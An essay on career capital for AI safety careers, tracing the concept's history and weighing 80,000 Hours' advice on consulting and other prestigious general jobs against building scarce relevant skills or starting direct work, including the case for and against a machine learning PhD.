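# Career Capital for AI Safety Work: Preparing First, Starting Now, and the Choice Between Breadth and Depth

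## What career capital is

Career capital is anything a person accumulates that puts them in a better position to contribute later: skills, connections, credentials, character and savings. Career advisers use the idea to compare jobs, because a job that achieves little today may still prepare someone to achieve a good deal in ten years. The idea matters especially to people who want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which range from criminals misusing AI models to AI systems escaping human control. They can spend some years in consulting, at a technology company, in graduate school or in government before moving into AI safety, or they can start safety work at once and learn there.

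Much of the advice on this choice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers in which they can do good. It is named for the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its founder, Benjamin Todd, built it from a student society in Oxford into an organization with more than fifty staff.

### The five components

In the current edition of its career guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* divides career capital into five parts.

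Skills and knowledge are the most important part of career capital, since they are what a person has to offer. Daniel Ziegler could write code when he left college and wanted to do technical AI safety research. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at the AI company OpenAI, to ask how to get into the field. He then spent six weeks with a housemate studying deep reinforcement learning, a way of training neural networks by trial and reward. They read 20 to 30 papers and practised writing the core algorithms. By the end, Ziegler knew enough to start as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours thinks this route saved him at least several years. But one success picked for a career guide is weak evidence that six weeks is usually enough.

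Connections are the people who might hire, advise, teach or work with someone later. In AI safety, people often make them through a fellowship, a temporary and usually paid placement with a mentor. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* catalogues the projects that four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) were offering in December 2026. A newcomer who does a project at one of these fellowships gets to know at least one established researcher.

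Credentials give people who don't know a candidate reason to believe the candidate has the skills. 80,000 Hours uses the word broadly, for a law degree, a reference, a reputation or a programmer's public code. These are worth separating because employers may weigh them differently. A credential in the narrow sense is a formal mark of ability from an institution, such as a PhD in machine learning. Demonstrated work is output that an employer can inspect directly, such as Ziegler's coding projects or a published policy memo. A calibrated reference is a judgement by someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knows, as is often the case with a fellowship mentor.

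Character covers traits such as honesty, humility and sound judgement. If an employee of an AI company finds a dangerous ability in a new model a week before its launch, whether they tell their managers depends on their character. 80,000 Hours adds that colleagues and incentives shape a person's character over time, so a job can lower someone's career capital as well as raise it.

Runway is how long a person could live without pay. A software engineer who has saved $60,000 and spends $4,000 a month has fifteen months to study machine learning and apply for safety jobs. Spending $3,000 a month would extend that to twenty. A high salary adds less runway than it seems to if spending rises with it.

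The components of career capital help build one another, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is best to start with skills. *Our new series on building skills* (2024) argues that earning credentials and meeting people are much easier for someone who already has something useful to offer.

### Where the term came from

Management researchers were using the term "career capital" in 1999, though 80,000 Hours credits it to *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, a 2012 book by the computer scientist Cal Newport.

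The idea of career capital grew out of work on people who move between employers instead of climbing the ladder at one. Michael Arthur, a management scholar, recalled in 2014 that he and Robert DeFillippi had convened a symposium on "the boundaryless career" in 1993. In 1995, Arthur and colleagues described what a worker carries from job to job as three "ways of knowing": knowing why (motivation and a sense of purpose), knowing how (skill), and knowing whom (relationships). *The New Careers* (Arthur, Inkson and Pringle, 1999) used "career capital" in two chapter titles, one on turning competencies into it and one on investing it. *The Intelligent Careers Framework*, a systematic review of 179 articles published up to October 2025, traces the label to that book and a 2001 paper by Inkson and Arthur.

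The book drew on the working lives of 75 men and women, from top managers to a garbage collector. In *The New Careers*, a review of the book, Heaton (2001) explains that a qualification gets a graduate a first job, and the job supplies expertise and contacts that the next employer values. Heaton also notes that the book's authors acknowledged a limit to their work, which aimed to find out what was happening to careers and not to tell anyone how to manage one.

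Newport turned the idea into advice. He was already using the term on his blog by June 2011, when he argued in *On Minecraft and the Launch of Project Remarkable* (Newport, 2011) against choosing work by "passion". He advised people to get good at something rare and valuable, then use that to shape the career they want. In *So Good They Can’t Ignore You*, a Chicago Booth interview about his book, he defined career capital as the sum of a person's rare and valuable skills. This definition is narrower than the 1999 usage, which included relationships and motives.

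80,000 Hours had adopted the term by July 2013, when Todd divided it into skills, network and "CV points". The EA Forum's *Career capital*, last edited in 2022, lists skills, connections, credentials and runway, meaning savings to live on. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The current list of five adds character. The management researchers had meant only non-financial assets, so runway departs from the original sense, but including it is useful for anyone who has to give up a salary to change fields.

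### General and specific, transferable and relevant

Economists have long treated skills as capital. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) analyses training as an investment, with a cost now and higher earnings later. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. A machinist trained in the army can work in steel and aircraft firms, and a doctor who interns at one hospital can work at another. An expanded version, published as a chapter in the third edition of Becker's book (Becker, 1994), contrasts this with specific training, which raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Fighter pilots and astronauts, for example, learn much that has little civilian use. On a smaller scale, any new employee has to learn how the organisation works. Becker thought much on-the-job training was a mixture of general and specific.

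The distinction determines who pays. If training is perfectly general and firms compete for workers, rivals will bid the trained worker's wage up by the full gain in productivity. The firm that did the training can recover nothing, so it will not bear the cost. The worker bears it, through a lower wage while learning:

W₀ = MP₀′ − C

Here W₀ is the wage during training, MP₀′ is the value of what the worker could have produced by working instead of training, and C is the full cost of the training, including lost working time. With specific training, the firm and the worker share the cost. If the firm collects a fraction *a* of the return, the wage becomes W₀ = MP₀′ − (1 − *a*)C, and setting *a* to zero gives the case of general training. On this account, workers who accept low pay in a job that teaches widely useful skills are paying for skills they will keep.

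Becker's exception is the military, which paid for general training and then offered skilled people less than the civilian market did. It found trainees easily but had great difficulty keeping them, and well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. A charity that pays for an AI safety fellowship is in a similar position because the fellowship's graduates can take what they learned to any technology company.

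Career advisers make a related distinction between transferable and relevant career capital. Transferable career capital, such as general professional skills or experience at a well-known employer, is useful across many jobs and sectors. Relevant career capital is useful mainly in the field a person wants to enter, such as knowledge of how a legislature works for someone going into AI policy. 80,000 Hours used to call the transferable kind "flexible", and the contents page of its guide *80000 Hours* (2017) lists failing to build it as one of two common early mistakes.

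This distinction matches Becker's only loosely, because he separates one firm from all the others rather than a field from the rest of the economy. Machine learning is general training by his definition, because many firms will pay for it, but it is also relevant career capital for a future safety researcher. Skills that are both general and relevant make the choice somewhat easier for people who happen to be good at them.

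Career capital can lose value when someone changes fields. Newport told his interviewer that drastic moves leave people with almost no leverage, and gave the example of someone who has worked in IT for ten years and wants to analyse shares. The interviewer had known a man in that position who got into an investment firm by taking an IT job there, which Newport agreed made far more sense.

### What a job is worth, now and later

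A job contributes something while a person holds it, and it also changes what that person can contribute afterwards. The management researchers saw this from the worker's side. Heaton reports their contrast between benefits that end with the job, such as pay, and benefits that persist after it, such as experience. Todd's 2013 scheme applied the same split to doing good. It scored a job on immediate impact (the size of a person's contribution times the effectiveness of the cause) and, separately, on career capital. A later version, which Pablo, in *Career framework*, another entry on the effective altruism forum, summarises, can be written as a formula:

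(career capital + role impact + supportive conditions) × personal fit

The formula adds the first three terms and multiplies the sum by fit. A job with little immediate impact can therefore still score well if it builds enough career capital, but poor fit lowers the value of all three terms.

Advisers give career capital the most weight at the start of a career, partly because there is more time to use it. Suppose a person with forty working years ahead spends one of them preparing and contributes nothing that year. If every year counts the same and the gain lasts, preparing increases their total contribution if it raises what they contribute in the other 39 years by more than 1/39, or about 2.6%. For a person with five working years left, the gain would have to exceed 25%.

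The other reason is that people differ enormously in how much they can contribute, and most are far from their peak when they start. 80,000 Hours cites a large American study in which average earnings more than doubled between 25 and 55 and peaked around 50. Output peaks around 30 in pure mathematics, theoretical physics and lyric poetry, around 40 in psychology and chemistry, and around 50 in history and medicine. A founder aged 50 is about twice as likely as one aged 30 to sell a company or take it public successfully. 80,000 Hours concludes from figures like these that output commonly rises two to five times as people advance in a career.

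This is decent evidence that people get better at established work, but weaker evidence about AI safety. Earnings measure what employers will pay, not how much good someone does. The studies also cover old fields, where newcomers have decades of knowledge to absorb. Much of AI safety is brand new, and 80,000 Hours concedes in a note that people reach the forefront of such fields faster because there is not much expertise to acquire.

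A later peak also does not justify every kind of preparation. 80,000 Hours compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at Deloitte, the professional services firm, followed by a move to the nonprofit. The detour makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior job at the nonprofit, because the person gives up two years of useful work to take it.

### Who does AI safety work

Direct work means a job whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI. Several kinds of employer offer most of it. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, employ researchers and engineers to study how models behave, test them for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Universities house research groups and train doctoral students. Governments hire technical staff for bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, as well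 as the officials and legislative aides who write and enforce rules.

Nonprofits do research, policy analysis and advocacy. One of them, METR, tests new models from the large companies and studies the risks they pose. It had 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Business Insider story that the Chinese financial site 金融界 retold in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money to grow but could not find the people. All four kinds of employer also need managers, recruiters, and communications and operations staff, and most of those jobs require no machine learning.

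The label "AI safety" now covers a wide range of jobs. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reported in October that LinkedIn had counted 91% more AI safety vacancies than a year earlier. Its examples included child-safety policy at Google and a compliance programme at Meta. Those are worthwhile jobs, but the total gives little idea of how many posts exist for someone whose main worry is losing control of advanced AI. Senior people are in short supply, yet applicants for junior posts still face rejection. Garg, who had spent some months applying for short research posts in AI safety, reported being mostly unsuccessful so far.

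### Three positions

Advice on preparing for this work falls into three camps. The first holds that people should start in prestigious general jobs, such as consulting, because these build transferable career capital and keep many options open. The second holds that people should first build the scarce skills that the most useful jobs require, wherever they can learn them fastest. 80,000 Hours started out closer to the first camp and later moved to the second. The third holds that people should take direct work as soon as they can get it, because the work is urgent and doing it is the best training for it.

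The camps disagree partly about facts. They differ on how many years people have to influence how AI transforms the world before it does so. They also disagree about whether AI safety employers hire on degrees and famous names, work they can inspect, or recommendations from people they trust, and whether the field rewards several combined competences or one deep one. Other disputes concern how much it helps to know the right people and live in the city where they work, and how many people who leave to prepare elsewhere come back.

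## Prestigious general jobs first: consulting, finance and large companies

Consulting, finance, law and technology take a very large share of the graduates who could have worked almost anywhere. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, reports that more than half of Harvard students go into one of the four. Some people who worry about AI take these jobs for a few years as preparation. 80,000 Hours encouraged this for a while but later changed its mind.

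Management consulting is the usual example. Consultants advise companies and governments on how to work better, typically in projects lasting a month or two. McKinsey, Bain and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) are the most prestigious. The "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do consulting alongside accounting and auditing, and are easier to get into.

### The case for a famous first employer

Most new graduates are not very good at office work. They have spent years answering well-defined questions, and many have never run a meeting, read a set of accounts or worked for a demanding boss. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 survey of 237 employers in which only half thought recent graduates were proficient in basics such as professionalism and communication. A large consulting firm has the money to train new graduates. It runs formal courses and gives them experienced supervisors and hardworking colleagues.

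The firm's name also helps, even if the training turns out to be poor. Top consulting firms accept about 1–3% of applicants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, a career review by Nick Beckstead (2015). An employer who has never met a candidate can assume that McKinsey screened them for intelligence and diligence, but can't assume the same of an unknown start-up.

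The pay also lets people build savings faster than most first jobs do. The review put starting pay at $60,000 to $105,000 and mid-level pay at around $280,000, though those figures are now old. Todd (2017), in *80,000 Hours*, the printed version of the charity's guide, recommended having enough savings to live on for at least six months for security, and for 12 to 18 months for anyone planning a major career change.

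Consulting also suits people who don't know what they want. Consultants see several industries in a couple of years, and many leave after two or three years for business school, investment firms, former clients or the civil service.

80,000 Hours made this case throughout the mid-2010s. *Our advice in three minutes*, its summary from about 2015, lists the most common changes people made after talking to its advisers. One was to put more weight on transferable career capital, which led many of them to consider consulting and software engineering more seriously.

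The 2017 guide gave the fullest version. Todd told the story of "Kate" (a pseudonym), who joined a nonprofit straight from university and soon hit a ceiling. She went back to the corporate sector for several years, and Todd thought she would have ended up ahead if she had started there. Leaders of effective nonprofits had told 80,000 Hours that people usually advance faster in companies because the training is better, and that they hired from companies. Todd's success story was Rob Mather, who worked in sales and management consulting before he founded the Against Malaria Foundation and credited those jobs with teaching him to manage and persuade.

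The argument behind the stories was that people know least about where they will end up at the start of their careers, so they should build career capital that is useful almost anywhere. People's interests change more than they expect. The most pressing problems change too. In the 1960s, hardly anyone had heard of climate change. Occupations can also appear or vanish within a decade.

The nonprofit leaders' testimony carries some weight because they do the hiring. But a charity that distributes mosquito nets needs different people from a group that studies how neural networks deceive their users, and neither Kate's story nor Mather's involves AI. Todd also qualified his advice more than his readers seem to have noticed. He recommended consulting to people who were "really unsure what to do long-term", and thought that anyone with a clearer idea could probably find something better. He said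 the best career capital came from impressive achievements rather than brand names.

### Ngo's defence of credentials and networks

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, defended outside jobs on different grounds in *The career and the community* (March 2019). He advised most effective altruists to spend at least their first few years building career capital instead of working for the movement's own organisations. 80,000 Hours had recently argued that the movement lacked people with particular skills, and Ngo feared that readers would concentrate on skills and neglect everything else that makes a person influential. He was excited about CSET, a Washington think tank on technology and security, largely because Jason Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how American politics works. He thought much of the value of getting into Harvard or the start-up programme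 Y Combinator came from the signal, the contacts and the money.

Ngo's case starts from the claim that new graduates don't achieve much. He guessed that they need between six months and two years in a first job before the good they do outweighs their salary and the supervisor's time they take up. If so, they lose little by spending that time elsewhere. He also assumed that the most important skills transfer well. In his view, someone who has led one team can lead most others, and a PhD matters more for the research skills it teaches than for its topic.

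In other respects he thought outside jobs were better. Effective altruists were mostly young, so nearly all the best mentors worked elsewhere. Once a person can reach nearly everyone in the movement through one introduction, further contacts inside it are worth less, while each outside contact adds to the network the whole movement can draw on. Organisations would gain too, because previous experience makes candidates easier to judge and new staff easier to manage. Some people would also turn out to be brilliant at the outside job. A student who spent two years on the track to becoming a senior executive at the World Bank would have a much better idea of the odds of succeeding, though it would not be sensible to advise a student to stake a career on it from the start.

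Ngo thought that people who came back to direct work might be more than ten times as valuable as they would have been as new graduates. He called this very uncertain and marked the assumptions he had not properly justified. The comparison is also the wrong one for anybody choosing between the two routes. A consultant with three years' experience will certainly be more useful than a new graduate, but someone who spent those three years doing safety work will have improved too. Ngo's estimate is therefore about the value of experience in general, and is little evidence for the value of getting it at Bain.

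The essay also favors famous employers less than it first appears to. Ngo's ideal outside jobs were a PhD with a professor who cares about supervision and a post at a start-up under a successful serial entrepreneur. He mentions consulting mainly as a way to earn money for donations and savings. He thought credentials were often overrated and that many people keep collecting career capital without ever using it. He took seriously the risk of value drift, a gradual change in what a person cares about.

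Ngo did address the worry that the good jobs would be gone by the time people came back. He predicted that the number of jobs would keep growing fairly fast, and faster if organisations could hire people who needed no supervision. That seems right so far for AI safety, judging by METR's trouble finding staff.

### Why 80,000 Hours withdrew the advice

By then, 80,000 Hours had been trying to correct its advice on career capital for over a year. In a December 2017 entry in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, the staff wrote that the career guide had led some of its keenest readers to focus on consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, which they thought were rarely the best first jobs for people focused on its top problems. They also wrote that the guide had overemphasised flexibility and that another page had ranked consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of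 a list of careers. They planned to publish a clarification in January. A year later they had drafted two long articles but published neither, and the guide's old chapter on career capital was still misrepresenting their views. They added a warning to it and admitted that they should have done so a year earlier.

The full retraction came in 2019, in Benjamin Todd's *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths* for 80,000 Hours. Todd had met people who stopped looking once they had a consulting offer, and even people with PhDs from top programmes in relevant subjects who thought they needed to do consulting as well.

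His main example compared strategy consulting with a job at a good nonprofit that works on a pressing problem. He chose consulting because he thought it was the best of the prestigious corporate jobs, and the nonprofit because people often considered it the worst option for career capital. He reasoned that if consulting could not clearly beat the nonprofit job, it would compare even less well with working at an AI company or going to graduate school.

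Todd accepted that consulting firms hire impressive people and have large alumni networks. But consultants mostly meet each other and managers in the industries they advise, while someone who wants to work on AI needs to meet people who know the subject, share their aim and might mentor them. Ngo had valued outside contacts because the movement lacked them, and Todd conceded that some of those contacts might later become involved.

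The nonprofit was more clearly the better place to gain knowledge. Consultants Todd knew had learned about IT systems at Japanese banks, mergers and acquisitions law, and sewage companies.

Consulting did better on skills, since it teaches communication, problem-solving and general professionalism. But it is a poor way to learn management, because consultants rarely manage anyone in their first few years, while junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers quite soon. Consultants learn something about operations, but mostly how to improve existing systems at huge organisations. Most of the organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended had fewer than 50 employees and needed somebody to set up payroll or hiring from scratch.

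The firm's name counts for less than it seems to, because although time at McKinsey signals intelligence and diligence, someone who can get an offer there can usually prove both already, for instance with a good degree. For a career in AI policy, Todd thought a year at the Center for the Governance of AI, which was then at Oxford, might impress employers more than a year at a company. In academia, a corporate job could count slightly against a candidate.

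Runway was the only component on which he thought consulting was clearly better, and even there people often told him they had saved less than they hoped because their colleagues spent so much.

This comparison is fair for someone who has both offers, but many people don't. Ngo had pointed out that the most sought-after organisations in the movement took roughly the top 1% of an already self-selected pool of applicants. 80,000 Hours granted that the average job in its alternative categories was usually worse than an offer from one of the top three consulting firms, but argued that anyone with such an offer had a decent chance at the best entry-level jobs elsewhere.

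Todd put numbers on this. A person who could get an offer from a top consulting firm would, he thought, have a 65% or better chance of finding something better by searching more widely. The alternatives he had in mind included:

- research assistant posts at top think tanks
- jobs with members of Congress
- graduate study in economics or machine learning
- jobs at AI companies, including some non-technical ones
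- promising start-ups
- anything that might lead to an unusual achievement.

Todd also guessed that consulting was the best option for about 10% of the sort of people who might get in. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of such people have a better option somewhere but would fail to find it or get it. He derived neither number from data, and both are best read as expressions of his confidence.

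Hiring calendars make the search harder, because consulting firms make offers around September, while graduate schools and most other employers decide between December and February. A student may therefore have to accept or refuse an offer from McKinsey before hearing from anyone else. Todd recommended testing the alternatives before the final year of university, for example with a policy internship.

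#### The track record

Todd also drew on 80,000 Hours' seven years of advising, during which it had watched a number of people enter prestigious corporate jobs and then return to work with a social purpose. In most cases they did not seem to have more useful skills, or to have reached more senior positions, than people who had focused on impact throughout. Some people in the second group had raised millions of dollars for charity, founded new fields or got into Y Combinator. Todd concluded that the corporate group had gained no obvious boost, though it was not clear that they were worse off.

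This is an impression, with no proper comparison group. Nobody matched the two groups by ability or ambition, or decided in advance what would count as getting ahead. The corporate group includes only people who came back, which leaves out anyone who liked banking and stayed. In the other group, an adviser is more likely to remember someone who founded a field than people who left a struggling nonprofit. These biases push in different directions, and the article doesn't give enough information to tell which is larger.

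The article's two named cases are more vivid but no stronger as evidence. Lewis Bollard spent a year at Bain and later became a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. He said he had gone into consulting partly as "a cop out", because he was not ready to work full-time on animal advocacy, and that he had mainly learned about particular industries. But he also said that people heading for nonprofit management could learn really useful skills there. The other case is Todd himself, who would probably have gone into investing if he had not started 80,000 Hours, and who thought starting it had given him better career capital. He may be right, but people who like their lives tend to judge their past choices favorably.

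#### What had changed since 2015

Todd gave five reasons for changing his view. 80,000 Hours had shifted its recommendations towards policy and research jobs in niche areas, and companies are not the best way into those. It had become less enthusiastic about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate. It thought flexibility mattered less, partly because it was more confident about which problems were most pressing and partly because other routes had good fallbacks too. It had seen more careers play out. And it had come to think that young people learn most by trying jobs they might do for decades, which for most of its readers did not include consulting.

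Only the fourth reason is evidence about how well consulting prepares people. The other four mostly follow from having decided what to work on, so they matter a lot to someone who has settled on AI safety and much less to someone still choosing between AI, climate policy and medicine. The 2017 guide had recommended consulting to the second kind of person. The two positions are therefore closer than "retraction" suggests, and the biggest practical change was in the reader 80,000 Hours had in mind.

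Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had probably erred by promoting the memorable idea that a consultant might do more good than a charity worker, without appreciating how hard that idea would be to dislodge. It had published clarifications as early as 2015, but years later its advisers were still meeting readers who overvalued corporate jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* gives the advice that replaced it in 2023, which is to get good at something useful and have specific back-up plans instead of relying on general transferability.

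### Who should still take the consulting job

80,000 Hours thought consulting might still be the best choice for people who would be a bad fit for all the alternatives, and for practical people who want to work in government or run an organisation's operations. An offer from one of the top three firms is worth much more than one from elsewhere, and anyone who could excel there should take that seriously. The case for consulting is also stronger in Europe, where there are fewer good start-ups and governments have less influence over new technologies than in the United States. It is weakest for researchers and for anyone who already has a relevant PhD.

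Students can get part of the benefit from an internship, which puts the firm's name on their CV before they graduate, without a two-year commitment.

Todd suggested that people already in consulting try something closer to their long-term aim after two or three years, since by then they probably have most of what the job can give them. He made exceptions for those in the top tenth of their cohort and those who needed more savings. Until they leave, consultants could ask for projects that involve AI or policy. A year spent helping a health ministry buy AI systems, for example, would give them knowledge that an AI governance team could use.

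### Banking, corporate law and large technology companies

Todd thought the same arguments applied more strongly to the other jobs, since consulting was the best candidate. Investment bankers and corporate lawyers build narrower skills and networks than consultants do. The 2017 guide had already rated consulting above both because it was growing, led to more career options and gave juniors more interesting work. Law also requires expensive training first.

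Banking pays better, so it has a clearer advantage for building runway, but it also has greater drawbacks. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 531 banking professionals by Wall Street Oasis, an online finance community, in which junior bankers averaged 74 hours of work a week. Respondents rated their mental health at 8 before they took the job and 6.2 afterwards. Unhappy people may have been more likely to respond, but a 74-hour week leaves little time to study machine learning in the evenings, even for people whose mental health doesn't suffer.

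The value of a job at a large technology company depends more on the role. A product manager who runs advertising tools at Google gets a famous name on their CV, good pay and skills that other technology companies want, but learns fairly little about AI risk. On Todd's test, that job resembles consulting. He was more positive about jobs in a relevant team or skill, such as AI or information security, because they build both relevant and transferable career capital. Machine learning engineering is the clearest example.

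### Automation and the odds of promotion

Since 2019, the risk of automation by AI has become an argument against the general route. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours describes standardised junior office jobs, such as those that involve making a lot of PowerPoint slides, as among the easiest for AI to replace, and concludes that the big-company track has become less attractive, or at least riskier. In 2017, Todd had used automation as an argument for flexible career capital and listed management, marketing and engineering among the safest fields. By 2023, the concern had shifted to higher-paid jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* reported a 2020 analysis predicting that AI would most affect jobs between the 70th and 99th percentiles of income, which probably include most consultants, bankers and lawyers.

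This may matter even to people who plan to leave after two years because, as Becker argued, trainees pay for general skills through lower wages. If AI can do trainees' work, their output is worth less, so the firm has to pay juniors less or hire fewer of them, and the training could disappear along with the work.

The Dutch journalist Simon van Teutem takes a harsher view, calling consulting, finance and law the "Bermuda triangle of talent" because so many able people disappear into them. 80,000 Hours rejects what it calls the "fully negative position". It has worked with many people who learned a lot in such jobs and then moved to something they found more meaningful. It still lists large organisations as an option, after six other categories, but objects that there are often faster routes.

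One reason is promotion. Suppose an established organisation has one manager for every five juniors and is not growing. Juniors leave after three years and managers stay for nine. Over a junior's three years there is a one-in-three chance that the manager's job comes free, and five people want it:

0.33 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.07, or about 1 in 15

Now suppose the organisation doubles in size every three years. It needs one additional manager for each existing one. 80,000 Hours also allows a 25% chance that the present manager moves up to a new, higher tier:

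(0.33 + 1 + 0.25) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.32, or about 1 in 3

Nearly all of the difference comes from growth. The calculation somewhat overstates the odds in the growing organisation, because it assumes that every vacancy goes to one of the original five juniors. There will be ten juniors once the organisation has doubled after three years, and if all ten had an equal chance, the odds would be about 16%, still more than twice those in the static organisation. Outside hires would reduce the odds in both. The bigger problem is that few employers double every three years, and a small one that is trying to may collapse instead. 80,000 Hours warns that many small organisations are dysfunctional.

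The example also doesn't describe McKinsey very well, because consulting firms may grow too, and a consultant may want something other than a promotion from the job. For those who do want to stay, 80,000 Hours' *New in-depth profile on management consulting* put the chance of becoming a partner at about 10%, with a great deal of dedication. The arithmetic is more useful as a reason to look at AI safety organisations that are growing quickly. Somebody who joins one at 35 people could be managing a team while a friend at a bank is still in a junior role.

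### Where former consultants go

There is little evidence on how consultants fare when they move into AI safety. Management Consulted's *Consultants have found an unlikely new career path* (2026) reports that the company's chief operating officer, Namaan Mian, told Business Insider in July that AI safety and governance were gaining popularity "anecdotally" among people leaving the industry, though technology, start-ups, private equity and venture capital remained common destinations. This doesn't show how many found jobs in the field. A network that advises consultants on moving into work with more social benefit has coached over 500 of them individually and helped bring about a little more than 30 moves, or about 6%. Those moves were into work on any cause, not only AI, and some of the 500 may never have meant to leave.

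80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that experts see senior management, strategy and operations staff as a significant bottleneck in AI safety. They want applicants who can manage people, build systems that still work as an organisation grows, and reason well about strategy. A consultant will have practised strategic reasoning. But the review singles out people who have held senior positions at a growing nonprofit or start-up, and someone who leaves McKinsey after two years has probably not managed anyone yet.

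## Scarce, relevant skills first

People in the second camp start from the job they eventually want and look for the quickest way to prepare for it, even if that means going somewhere that isn't well known. 80,000 Hours has given roughly this advice since 2023.

### How the advice changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, 80,000 Hours relaunched the career guide it had replaced four years earlier with a more serious series of articles. Readers had spent less time on the articles than the staff expected, and a user survey suggested that people who changed careers were more likely to have used the old guide. 80,000 Hours therefore kept the guide's structure but rewrote its advice on career capital. It no longer described going without transferable career capital as a mistake, and told readers to focus on "getting good at something that's useful".

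Under the 2023 advice, a skill no longer had to be useful almost everywhere, as long as somebody working on an important problem needed it. Someone who spends two years learning how governments control exports of computer chips gains little that a bank or a hospital would pay for, but that is fine under this advice if a think tank needs the knowledge.

In its 2024 series on skills, 80,000 Hours corrected readers in the other direction because it thought many of them had come to undervalue career capital and were choosing jobs for their immediate impact. Its main argument was that a few jobs achieve far more than the rest, and that career capital is one of the main ways to get into them.

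Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 jobs in a field, 90 achieve one unit of good, nine achieve ten and one achieves a hundred. Someone who lands in one of them at random can expect to achieve 2.8 units. If two years of training changes the odds to 85% for an ordinary job, 12% for a good one and 3% for the best, the expected good rises to about 5 units, even though they will still most likely end up in an ordinary job.

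The argument only works if training is what gets people into the top jobs, but luck matters too. 80,000 Hours lists being in the right place at the right time among the main ingredients of expertise, and Todd says meeting the philosopher Toby Ord as an undergraduate shaped his whole career.

The 2026 edition, which Penguin published in May, puts more weight on speed. It still opens its chapter on career capital with Kate, who joined a nonprofit too early, but it also warns against the opposite mistake of collecting general credentials for years when something useful was already within reach. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Lauren Kuhns, who went from a psychology master's in Amsterdam into a PhD despite her doubts. She left academia as soon as she finished and found that the doctorate did little to help her get the jobs she wanted.

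To avoid this, 80,000 Hours suggests asking people a few steps ahead in the field, especially those who advanced unusually fast, what would let a newcomer contribute most within a year. It also suggests asking oneself whether a job would still appeal if one could never tell anyone about it. Someone who would no longer want it was probably after the prestige. People who don't yet know where they are heading should go wherever they would learn fastest, even if that means working with an excellent mentor at an obscure organisation.

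80,000 Hours sorts the jobs that tend to pass these tests into six categories:

- small, growing organisations that perform well, including start-ups that apply existing AI to important problems
- established routes into policy, such as fellowships, think tanks and jobs with politicians
- graduate school in a carefully chosen subject
- three to twelve months spent learning a skill that employers value and can check
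- anything at which the person might excel, even if it seems a bit random
- useful work straight away, learning on the job.

The fifth category looks out of place in a strategy built on relevance. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Romil Depala, a magician who was choosing between consulting and a possible television show in India. He never sold the show, but he learned how online videos reach huge audiences and now helps AI risk nonprofits get more views. 80,000 Hours says that the less relevant the field, the bigger the success has to be, so this route suits very few people.

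The third camp recommends the sixth category to everyone. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct work is sometimes the best training, and says that when two options build about equal career capital, people should take the one that does more good now. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about people who can't yet get a good direct job, or who could get a much better one after some training.

### The machine learning PhD

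Graduate school takes longest of the six, so it is the hardest test of the idea that preparation should be quick.

#### What it teaches

On AI safety teams, research leads choose the questions and decide how to respond to results, while research contributors write the code and run the experiments. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the vast majority of leads have a PhD, and its main benefit is practice at setting and carrying out a research agenda. Contributors often learn more by working as software or machine learning engineers than by doing a PhD.

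Gleave gives the fullest argument for a PhD in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. Research leads need research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. People acquire it by having ideas and finding out which ones fail. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often see at once that it won't work and explain why. A student who brings a new idea every week might get feedback on fifty ideas a year instead of two.

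Someone who quit a technical AI safety PhD in Germany describes nearly the reverse in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. Projects last for months or years, the student often works alone, and the supervisor they meet each week may not know the topic. Companies and nonprofits offer more check-ins and a team to learn from.

These two accounts compare a PhD with different alternatives. Gleave compares a good PhD with independent research, where a newcomer may have no mentor, and with engineering jobs, where someone else picks the questions. The former student compares a typical PhD with a well-managed team. Both think the mentor's quality matters enormously and advise applicants to question a supervisor's current students before accepting a place.

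Gleave concedes that a PhD does very little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. Universities reward publication, so students have to learn this elsewhere, for example by interning with a safety team. One critic in the essay's comments said that many programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing. The reply was that even a mediocre PhD teaches habits such as comparing against a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals, which safety research by people without that training often lacks.

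#### How long it takes and how many finish

Across all fields, people who received American doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme and 7.2 years from starting graduate study, according to a National Science Foundation survey that 80,000 Hours cites. 80,000 Hours says most American PhD students take more than seven years, but that is true only when counting from the start of graduate study, which includes any time spent on a master's. British doctorates usually take about four years, though universities there often want a master's first.

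Both medians leave out students who never finished. The completion figure that 80,000 Hours uses dates from 2007, when a Council of Graduate Schools project found that 56% of students across several science and humanities programmes finished within ten years. If that rate still held, fewer than a third of people who start a doctorate would have one 5.7 years later. The rate in machine learning may be quite different. These statistics also count a student who leaves in the third year for a safety job at Google DeepMind as a dropout, even though the PhD helped them get the job.

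Getting into a top machine learning programme also takes time. 80,000 Hours estimates that an applicant to a top-20 programme needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Some people spend a year or two as research assistants to get them.

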